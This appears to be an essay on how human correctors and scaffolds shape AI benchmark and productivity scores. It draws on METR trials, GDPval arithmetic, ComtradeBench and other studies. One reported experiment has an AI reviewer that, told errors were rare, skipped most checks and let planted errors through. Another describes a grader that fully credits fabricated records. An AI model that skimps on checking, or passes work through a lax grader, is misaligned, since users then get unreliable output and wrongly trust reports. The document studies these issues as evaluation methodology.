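| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

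More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the standard setup but made almost no difference with the adapter, where the model was already close to the maximum. The extra reasoning may have partly made up for the lost reasoning by letting the model work out the same things again before each move.

The choice of setup also changes which model scores highest. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's list of results, Astra leads with 100 percent and Fable has 97.7. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 without one.

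The Next Web's headline after the September results, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July test and scored only 38.3 percent, so most of the distance to 100 came from better models. The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and the adapted score is a better guide to products such as ChatGPT, which keep the model's reasoning. The Next Web reports that ARC Prize will now publish both scores.

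The ARC-AGI-3 score measures what ARC Prize calls relative human action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. Unlike a plain success rate, it is lower for a model that wins a level after many useless actions than for one that wins it directly. A random guesser would score badly even if it eventually finished. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels.

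In ARC-AGI-3, the penalty applies only to actions in the game, so a model can think for as long as its budget allows before each move without losing points, although ARC Prize publishes the cost in dollars beside the score. On the Trail Making Test, time spent thinking counts toward the score just as time spent correcting errors does.

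## People who correct the model's work

A software developer who works with an AI model reads its output, fixes or discards the bad parts, and hands over the result once it is good enough. If a researcher times this work, the model's mistakes appear mainly as extra minutes, much as a person's mistakes do on the Trail Making Test. These timed studies are the closest counterpart in AI research to the test's completion time. On the test, the examiner checks for errors while the person draws, so a person who makes none loses no time to correction. The developer, however, has to check the model's work even when it is right, and that time is included in the total.

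### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the best-known study of this kind, a trial run by METR. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

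Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI. They had predicted that it would shorten the tasks by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent.

Those models are long out of date, but the way the trial counted time is still instructive. After finishing a task, developers submitted the code to their project, where another developer usually reviewed it. The trial counted the time developers spent making changes the reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's own time. Because the projects had high standards, accepted code rarely contained mistakes. A bad suggestion from the model therefore usually took up more of the developer's time instead of causing the task to fail, just as a wrong line adds a few seconds under Reitan's rule.

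### Where the extra minutes went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 screen recordings. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and spent time writing requests to the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle a little more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the model's suggestions.

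Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. At those rates, the developer spent about 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up, and five waiting. The 11 minutes don't measure the model's errors, because some of that time went on reading code that turned out to be right. They also leave out the time the developer spent asking for a suggestion they then rejected, and any time spent writing the code by hand instead, which comes under other headings in the recordings.

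The result also depends on the person's skill with the tool. A vague request can produce bad code that a clearer one would have avoided, and the time lost this way can't be distinguished from time lost to a weak model. Only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. But Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so inexperience with Cursor was probably not the main cause.

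The researchers identified five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. The model was unreliable, and the developers were too optimistic about it. The projects were large and complex, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the model lacked. The developers also knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help. The 19 percent figure therefore describes only these developers, models and projects. A newcomer to the same code might have saved time with the same model.

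The average can't show how often AI helped, either. Developers did each task only once, so nobody knows how long it would have taken under the other condition. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) re-analysed the trial's data and calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The size of the slowdown also depends on how it is calculated. The 19 percent figure is an average of proportional changes, while the developers' total hours rose by 24 percent after the same adjustment for difficulty.

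### METR's later results

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. For those ten, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent, with a plausible range from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer. For the new developers, it estimated a reduction of 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer.

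METR considers these results unreliable, largely because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI saved the most time, so the true saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

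Timing had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. The Trail Making Test avoids this because the person does one thing from start to finish while an examiner times them.

Asking people how much time they save is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers about the value of their work suggested an increase of only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR also warns that the estimates may be too high, since developers in its first trial had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points.

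METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November 2026, gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make the same script for training an AI model run faster. It randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

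Random assignment should spread skilled and unskilled users about evenly between the two models, so this design gives much better evidence about the models than a single total does. It still measures what people achieved with each model. Fable 5 may have made fewer errors, made errors that were easier to spot, or needed less supervision. The pilot covers one task and has no group that worked without AI.

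### GDPval's "fix it yourself" calculation

A simple calculation can show how much of the total time comes from checking and how much from failed drafts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations. Experts compared the models' work with human professionals' work without being told which was which. The researchers also estimated how much time a professional could save by asking a model for a draft, reviewing it, and doing the task by hand if the draft was not good enough.

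Lijo sets out the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5. An expert working alone takes an average of 404 minutes. The model takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft, and the expert takes 109 minutes to review it. Experts rated the draft better than the human's work 39 percent of the time, and the calculation counts only those drafts as acceptable. In the other 61 percent of cases, the expert does the whole task again. The expected time is

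4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one is acceptable. If each draft has a 39 percent chance, this takes 1/0.39, or about 2.6, drafts on average:

(4.5 + 109) / 0.39 = 291 minutes

The speed-up is then 1.39 times. If every draft were perfect but the expert still reviewed it, the work would take 113.5 minutes, a speed-up of 3.56 times. The table also includes two other cases, one in which nobody reviews the draft and one in which repairing a bad draft takes half as long as starting again.

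| What happens to the draft | Expected time | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews it | 4.5 min | 90 times |
| One try, then a full redo if it fails | 360 min | 1.12 times |
| New drafts until one is acceptable | 291 min | 1.39 times |
| One try, then a repair that takes half as long as a redo | 237 min | 1.71 times |
| Every draft is perfect, but the expert still reviews it | 113.5 min | 3.56 times |

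When OpenAI announced GDPval, it described models as roughly 100 times as fast as experts, which is close to the figure in the first row. That speed is for the model working alone, with no allowance for wrong drafts. The other rows describe the model and the expert together. In the last row, the expert's review takes 96 percent of the time, so even if the model wrote its perfect drafts instantly, the speed-up would rise only from 3.56 to 3.7 times.

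### What the calculation assumes

Lijo points out that the 1.12 figure is calculated as if a failed draft were worthless, whereas an expert can often fix one wrong table or rewrite a paragraph. If repairs took no time, the speed-up would be 3.56 times, even if most drafts contained an error. The same drafts could therefore produce any speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how long the mistakes take to fix.

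The figure for repeated tries assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success as the last. If the model always succeeds on the same 39 percent of tasks and fails the rest, a second draft will fail whenever the first did. An expert who asked for a second draft after every failure and then did the task by hand would need 429 minutes on average, which is longer than working alone.

The 39 percent may also understate the share of acceptable work, because a draft can be slightly worse than an expert's and still be good enough to use. The share depends on the reviewer too, since the experts who graded GDPval agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. A strict reviewer would reject more drafts and make the same model seem slower, much as a strict Trail Making examiner would send people back for near misses.

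The review time is also a stand-in, because it comes from the experts who graded the work for the benchmark. Someone who has to sign a document might read it more carefully than they did, and a busy employee might only skim it. GDPval also supplied complete written instructions for each task. In ordinary work, a person would have to spend time explaining the task to the model, which would reduce the saving.

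### Errors that the reviewer misses

GDPval's calculation also assumes that review catches every error. Lijo considers this the main weakness of studies that report only time saved. Lijo's title, *Counting the Bandages*, comes from a story about the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved 44 seconds, but he gave it up after spending two minutes bandaging a cut.

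Lijo writes the expected time for a task done with AI as

T = P + L + V + q × s × R

P is the time spent writing the request, L the time spent waiting, and V the time spent checking. The last part is the expected time for repairs, where q is the chance that the draft contains an error, s is the chance that the person finds it, and R is the time a repair takes. Careless checking shortens the total by reducing both V and s, since a person who misses an error spends no time repairing it. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, a lenient examiner likewise improved Ben's time by letting two of his errors pass.

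A trial of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The researchers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60 percent were right. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could later correct each wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

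Lijo also calculates that a sensible worker would keep checking until another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute. In the example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through takes up ten hours later on. The table applies Lijo's formulas to three cases.

| Drafts with an error | What the worker believes | Checking and repair | Finished work with an error |
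|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 20.7 min | 0.85% |
| 3% | 3% | 6.5 min | 0.85% |
| 30% | 3% | 8.5 min | 8.5% |

In the first two rows, one model is wrong ten times as often as the other, but the finished work is equally good because the worker checks the worse model's drafts for longer, stopping when the remaining risk has fallen to the same level. An evaluator could therefore tell which model was better from the time taken, but not from the quality of the finished work. In the third row, a worker who trusts the worse model too much finishes almost as quickly as someone using the better one, so only an independent check of the finished work would show the difference between the models.

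Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short financial briefs, each containing nine figures from company accounts, and could look up the true figures. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in about 30 percent of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true error rate, no errors remained after the review. When they gave a rate of 3 percent, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs still contained an error. Greater trust made the model check less, but it still corrected every error whose true figure it looked up.

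This supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse. The theory was less accurate about how much a reviewer checks, because the model nearly always looked up either everything or nothing instead of adjusting its effort gradually. The model was also told how much each check and each missed error would count against it, and people may behave differently when they have to judge that for themselves.

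The work of checking can also fall on people whose time nobody measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check, automated tools reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

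The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of its code afterwards. The AI-written code may have needed less correction than reviewers used to give it, or the automated tools may have caught the errors, or some errors may not have surfaced yet. The developers also chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot establish exactly how much of the increase AI caused. But a study that timed only the developers who wrote the code would not have measured the extra work for reviewers.

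### Longer tasks in conversation

People can also correct a model during a conversation by pointing out a mistake or changing direction before the model goes further. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for signs of this in two million records of how people used Claude in November 2025. Half came from chats on Claude's website and app, and half from the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model.

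For each kind of task, the researchers compared Claude's success rate with the time a person would need to do the work alone. They then estimated the task length at which Claude succeeds half the time. The table shows their results beside METR's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the records.

| Setting | Length of task with 50% success | Who chooses the tasks | Can a person redirect the model? |
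|---|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark | 2 hours | The evaluators | No |
| API | 3.5 hours | Users | Not within a single record |
| Chats | About 19 hours | Users | Yes |

These figures are for a 2025 model. METR's estimate for its successor, Opus 4.5, was already about five hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that newer models' abilities are also becoming harder to measure. The differences between the three settings matter more here than the figures.

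Users' corrections may not fully explain why Claude handles tasks more than five times as long in chat as through the API. Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation helps because it breaks a long task into smaller steps and lets the user correct each one. But the two settings differ in other ways. Users tend to bring tasks they expect Claude to manage, and people who chat with Claude give it different work than companies that build it into their software do. Each API record also contains only one request and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so a task that succeeded later could count as a failure.

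The API figure is almost twice METR's, although nobody could redirect the model within a single API record. So the choice of tasks and the method of scoring probably explain much of that gap, and they could also explain part of the larger gap for chats.

Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Anthropic checked these judgements against human ratings on a small set of conversations and describes them as right in direction but not exact. A model that overlooks an error while doing a task could overlook it again when grading the result.

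The 19-hour figure is especially sensitive to such mistakes because the researchers reached it by extending a line beyond most of their data. The average chat involved about three hours of human work and had a success rate of 67 percent. A straight line from that point to 50 percent at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point per hour. If Claude's grades overstated the success rate by five percentage points, correcting them would lower the estimate by almost five hours.

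### Experienced users

If the person's corrections affect the result, some people should get better results from the same model than others. In its March report on Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points when the researchers compared conversations within the same narrow types of task, and 4 points when they also accounted for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

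Differences among users affect a model's score, much as differences among Trail Making examiners affect a test-taker's. A user has much more influence than an examiner, though, because the user also sets the task and decides what counts as finished. Experienced users went back and forth with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a whole task at once, which fits the idea that they had learned to guide it.

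The comparison does not prove that they had learned anything. Early users may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude before Anthropic collected the data. Following the same people over time would help separate learning from these explanations. Claude graded these conversations as well, and may have recognised success more easily when the user had stated the goal clearly.

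### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

It is hardest to separate a person's contribution from a model's when they produce something that neither had produced before. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

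The proof's correctness is not in doubt. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed the result, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). GDPval's reviewers had no such automatic check, and an expert who spends 109 minutes on a draft can still miss an error.

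How much each of them contributed is less clear. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". By that account, Claude did more of the work towards the end, but the remark does not show how Alpöge guided it.

A mathematician might guide a model by supplying the central idea and leaving it to work out the details, or by letting it propose many ideas and steering it away from the hopeless ones. The finished proof could be the same, line for line, either way. Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, but the file need not contain the abandoned attempts or show who decided to abandon them.

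Counting the lines or hours each party contributed would not show how valuable each contribution was, because one sentence that sets a good direction might prevent months of wasted work.

People's memories of correcting a model's work are useful evidence, but the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had made them faster or slower. A full log of the person's interventions would be better evidence. The most direct test would be to give a model the same problem several times with different amounts of guidance, using a version that had not learned the solution in training.

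## Unaided capability and the capability of the whole system

A short argument favours reading a corrected score as a description of the whole system, the model together with its corrector:

1. A score describes whatever produced the result.
2. In a corrected evaluation, the corrector helps to produce the result.
3. The score therefore describes the model and the corrector together.
4. A claim about the model alone needs further evidence.

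The mathematician Terence Tao gave a supporting example in July 2025, around the time OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes his post in full. Olympiad contestants work alone, with four and a half hours for three problems. Tao imagined team leaders who steer students away from hopeless approaches, or who collect six solutions to each problem and submit only the best. With this help, a team that could not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably win gold, even though the students would still have written every solution.

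Mowshowitz replied that 99.99 percent of high-school students would almost always score zero even with most of this help. A gold medal won with help would therefore still be evidence of rare ability. This is consistent with the argument, because comparing the result with what ordinary students achieve with the same help is one kind of further evidence.

### The standardised examiner

The Trail Making Test looks like a counterexample, because clinicians treat the completion time as a measure of the patient's own ability. They justify this by noting that the people in the norms had the same help from the examiner. If a patient takes 120 seconds on Part B and people of the same age and schooling average 80, that help can't easily explain the gap.

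In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a more general version of this defence. They suggest that it makes sense to treat a part of the scaffold as belonging to the model if it stays the same in every evaluation of that model. By this reasoning, a test suite that every evaluator used would not count as outside help.

The defence justifies comparing people or models that had the same corrector, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do without it. If two patients finish in the same time but only one would have noticed a skipped circle without the examiner's help, the norms can't distinguish them. Similarly, if two models use the same test suite, their results can show which does better with it, but not whether either would do as well without it.

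Comparing scores is fair only if the corrector catches a similar share of each person's or model's errors. A Trail Making examiner watches every line, so this is roughly true except for near misses. Correctors in AI evaluations often catch a larger share of some models' errors than of others'.

### How the same corrector can reverse a ranking

Suppose model A makes an error on 10 percent of steps and model B on 5 percent. Both work with the same corrector, which catches 90 percent of A's errors but only 20 percent of B's. This could happen if A's errors usually crash the program, while B's are plausible wrong numbers that the test suite doesn't check.

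| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 10% | 5% |
| Errors the corrector catches | 90% | 20% |
| Steps with an error after correction | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of completing 20 steps without the corrector | 12% | 36% |
| Chance of completing 20 steps with the corrector | 82% | 44% |

B is three times as likely as A to finish the task unaided, but A is almost twice as likely as B to finish it with the corrector. This assumes that errors are independent and that the model repairs every error the corrector catches. If the corrector caught the same share of both models' errors, B would stay ahead. If it catches 20 percent of B's errors, A overtakes B once the corrector catches more than 60 percent of A's.

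A checker can catch one model's errors much more often than another's. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious errors. Stronger models' wrong answers tended to follow coherently from an early mistake, which made them convincing.

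If a model repaired every error that Qwen2.5-72B caught at those rates, the weaker model could make up to 2.6 times as many errors as the stronger one and still have fewer left after the repairs. Zhou and colleagues found that checking narrowed the gaps between models, though in their main example the stronger model stayed ahead. On 181 fairly easy problems, the larger of two Gemma 2 models led the smaller by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the lead was 2.5 points. Across whole sets of problems, the gap between a weaker and a stronger model usually shrank by 30 to 50 percent. An evaluator who saw only the filtered scores would therefore underestimate how much the unaided models differed.

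Changing the amount of correction can also change which model ranks first. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran three models of similar strength on 100 software-repair tasks with three scaffolds (also called harnesses). The minimal one had no retries or checks. The improved one retried failed tool calls and condensed the model's history. The full one also had the model check each step, checked for repeated actions, and could return the work to an earlier state.

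| Tasks solved | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

A different model leads in each column, but each score comes from only 200 attempts, so these leads could be due to chance. Kimi's half-point lead in the middle column is a single solved task. There is stronger evidence that the scaffold matters. Moving from the minimal to the full scaffold raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while models using the same scaffold never differed by more than five points. Some of the improvement from the full scaffold came from better handling of the model's history rather than from correcting its errors.

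The researchers chose models that were close in capability, so the experiment can't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. When models differ more, the choice of model can matter at least as much as the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that with the same minimal scaffold on a similar benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent.

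### Where the model ends

Another objection is that no model works alone. As Harding and Sharadin explain, a language model is at its core a mathematical function. It takes in a list of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the list. For the model to answer a question, other software has to turn the question into tokens, turn the model's scores into probabilities, and choose each next token. Harding and Sharadin count this software as background to the evaluation, but they consider doing so largely a convention. If so, it seems arbitrary to count some software as part of the model's normal operation and other software as outside help.

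A corrector acts differently when it finds an error, whereas the software that turns text into tokens does the same thing whether the model's answer is right or wrong. By this standard, the adapter that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in ARC-AGI-3 was not a corrector, even though it raised the score considerably.

The minimal scaffold behind an unaided score should therefore not react to the model's errors, and evaluators should describe it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system that the claim is about, such as its name and version, from the conditions under which it worked, including its tools, settings and computing budget. The description should include both, so that readers who draw the model's boundary elsewhere can work out what the score describes.

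### Faults that hide an ability

Some corrections have little to do with the ability an evaluation is meant to measure. For example, a model may correctly work out that an answer is 42 but write it outside the box that the grading software reads. A scaffold that moves the number into the box does none of the mathematics. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that loses marks only for layout arguably meets that standard, so correcting the layout reveals an ability the model already had.

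*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from its own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates, then remove the duplicates and summary rows and submit a clean list. When the scaffold handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama 3.3 70B collected about 83 percent of the records, as much as the other models tested that way. When the model had to write out and submit the list itself, it submitted an empty one, so its score of zero was a poor measure of how well it could collect data.

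Whether the scaffold's help reveals an ability or adds one depends on the claim being made about the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose that a score supports a claim about a model's capability only if the model made all the decisions the test is meant to measure. Otherwise, evaluators can give those decisions back to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system. The scaffold may submit the list of records if the claim is that Llama can collect them, but if the claim is that Llama can do the whole job unattended, submitting the list is part of the job and zero is the right score.

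A correction that only fixes formatting should work without access to the right answer. A scaffold can move 42 into the answer box whether or not 42 is correct. If it asks for a "better formatted" answer only when the answer is wrong, it reveals information from the answer key.

### Systems that people actually use

People who deploy AI often include checks, so the corrected score may be the one they need. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a strong case for evaluating whole systems. Their subject is alignment, which concerns whether an AI system behaves as people intend, but the reasoning applies to capability too. They write the behaviour of a system in use as

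B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour, M is the model, S is the scaffold and C is the context, including the users and the kind of work. In one example, two medical services use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The services behave differently, but testing the model alone could not distinguish them.

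This supports the argument's conclusion that a corrected score describes the whole system. It challenges only the assumption that people need to know what the model can do alone. Someone choosing a finished product may not need to know this, as long as the product has the same kind of corrector as the evaluation did. If the evaluation used an answer key to end revision at the right moment, the product can't match it, because nobody has an answer key for new problems. A human expert who helped during the evaluation may also be unavailable to customers.

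Companies also replace the model inside a product while keeping the scaffold, and a scaffold that helped the old model may not help the new one. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three models with four sets of instructions, including one that told the model to help users verify its answers. Raters who did not know which instructions the model had received scored that help from 0 to 2. With the verification instructions, Claude Opus 4.7's average rose from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with all four sets, and Llama 4 Scout did best with no special instructions. The study had only 180 conversations, about 15 for each combination of model and instructions, and the raters judged whether answers were easy to check, not whether they were right. But the contrast between Claude and GPT-4o is large enough that it is risky to assume a scaffold will help every model equally.

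### Four tests of what the corrector contributes

Evaluators can test how much the corrector contributes by pairing it with a poor model, removing it, replacing it with a weaker corrector, or making the task longer.

One way to check whether a high score is evidence of a model's capability is to give a poor model the same help. In ComtradeBench, the original scaffold handled failures, duplicates and submission. With that scaffold, two leading models both scored 97.5, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. Much of the scaffold's help was doing the model's work rather than correcting its errors, but the same check works for a corrector. If almost anything can get a high score with the same help, the score is very weak evidence about a particular model. If the poor model fails, as most students would at the Olympiad, the better model must be contributing something, but the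 check doesn't show how much.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then removed the help, so each model had to handle failures and duplicates and submit the list on its own. On a scale where 1 is a perfect list, the eight models' average scores across five tasks now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers also had to replace the original scoring software, which checked only the form of a submission, not whether its records were correct. It gave a list of invented records 0.987, the same score as the correct list. The table shows results on a task with duplicate records for four of the seven models they tested with both scaffolds and both scoring methods.

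| Model | With the scaffold's help, scored against the true records | Without help, original scoring | Without help, scored against the true records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

All seven models submitted identical lists with the scaffold's help, so better scoring alone could not distinguish them. When the help was removed, the original scoring still gave Llama more than half marks for entirely wrong work. Removing a corrector is therefore informative only if the scoring depends on whether the work is right. These figures come from five runs per model, but the differences are large.

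When it is impractical to run a task without any correction, an evaluator can substitute a weaker corrector. If the score drops sharply, the system depended on the quality of its corrector. A steady score is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the checker and found little difference on very easy or very hard problems, or when a strong model had written the answers, because neither checker helped much in these cases. An evaluator who compared only the two checkers might think both worked well, so the comparison should include a run with no checker wherever possible.

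Evaluators can also supply wrong information on purpose. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures how well a model does one step of a task when it works out the earlier steps itself, when it receives correct answers to them, and when it receives false ones. Supplying correct answers separates the model's ability on that step from its earlier mistakes. The false answers show how easily the model is misled, which matters when a corrector is sometimes wrong.

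Longer tasks expose the errors that a corrector misses. In the example with models A and B, 1 percent of the corrected A's steps still contain an error, so it completes 82 percent of 20-step tasks but only 37 percent of 100-step tasks. The extra steps should be similar to the original ones, because a longer task can introduce a new obstacle. One ComtradeBench task required models to write out 750 records, more than they could fit in a single submission. Every model that attempted it scored badly, and the researchers excluded it because it measured the limit on output length.

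### Extending an ability or only raising a score

A score that falls when evaluators remove the help does not by itself show that the system lacked the ability. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) distinguishes two ways a scaffold can raise a score. In *compensation*, the scaffold extends an ability that the system already has. In *contortion*, it raises the score without giving the system a dependable ability. To tell them apart, Reynolds proposes testing the system with its full scaffold, with a damaged one and with none. The table gives Reynolds's two invented examples, in which both systems look up facts equally well at first.

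| | Full scaffold | Damaged scaffold | No scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Contortion | 80% | 45% | 20% |

Under Reynolds's rules, a scaffold compensates if each stage lowers the system's score by less than 20 percentage points and leaves its relative strengths much the same. It contorts if damaging it lowers the score by more than 30 points or removing it causes a near-total collapse. Reynolds argues that official scores should come from tests with damaged or minimal scaffolds. A system that scores 90 percent with a contorting scaffold and 45 percent without it would then count as 45 percent capable.

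The three conditions are a good idea, because a gradual decline and a sudden collapse have different consequences for users. The thresholds are less convincing. Reynolds did not derive them from data, and a drop of 25 points when the scaffold is damaged fits neither category clearly. A system that starts at 25 percent can't lose more than 30 points, however much it depends on its scaffold. The result also depends on how badly the evaluator damages the scaffold.

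A large drop can also come from removing a very useful scaffold. In the ranking example, removing the corrector cuts model A's success rate on 20-step tasks from 82 to 12 percent, and model B's only from 44 to 36 percent. Reynolds's rules would probably class A's corrector as a contortion. But the drop measures only how much a system depends on help. A is still the better choice for a user who will always have that corrector, while B is better for one who won't.

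Reynolds also treats learning from feedback as an ability of the system itself. One proposed index measures how far the error rate falls between the first and last attempts, with a penalty for any increases. If a model starts with 80 percent errors, is repeatedly told only "incorrect, try again", and steadily improves to 20 percent, it scores 0.75. This score reflects the model's use of the feedback, although the evaluator detected the errors.

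This is a fair objection to crediting the corrector with all improvement after correction. But guessing can also raise the index. The random guesser in the earlier example with four-option questions would score 0.67. Evaluators would need to compare a model's improvement with that expected from guessing alone.

### Which score supports which claim

A model's low unaided score does not contradict its high score with corrections. The table lists four common claims and the evidence needed to support each one.

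| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model can do this work unsupervised | Unaided scores on the whole job, including its worst runs |
| The model can do this work with supervision | Scores with the corrector that users will have, along with its cost and the errors it misses |
| One model is more capable than another | Scores for both models with the same minimal scaffold, and ideally with several others |
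| A skilled user could achieve this much | The best results from capable people with good scaffolds and enough attempts |

A model with a good average score can still fail completely on occasional runs, which matters when it is used unsupervised. On ComtradeBench, without the scaffold's help, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored zero, while Haiku's worst scored 0.787. If nobody checked the results, a user couldn't tell which of GPT-5's lists to throw away. Each model had 50 runs, so rarer failures may not have appeared.

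Harding and Sharadin distinguish "the model can do this" from "a person can do this using the model". Claims about supervised use are of the second kind, so they depend on the person as well as the model. Results from experts who spotted most of a model's mistakes don't show that beginners would do equally well. Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users get better results from the same models.

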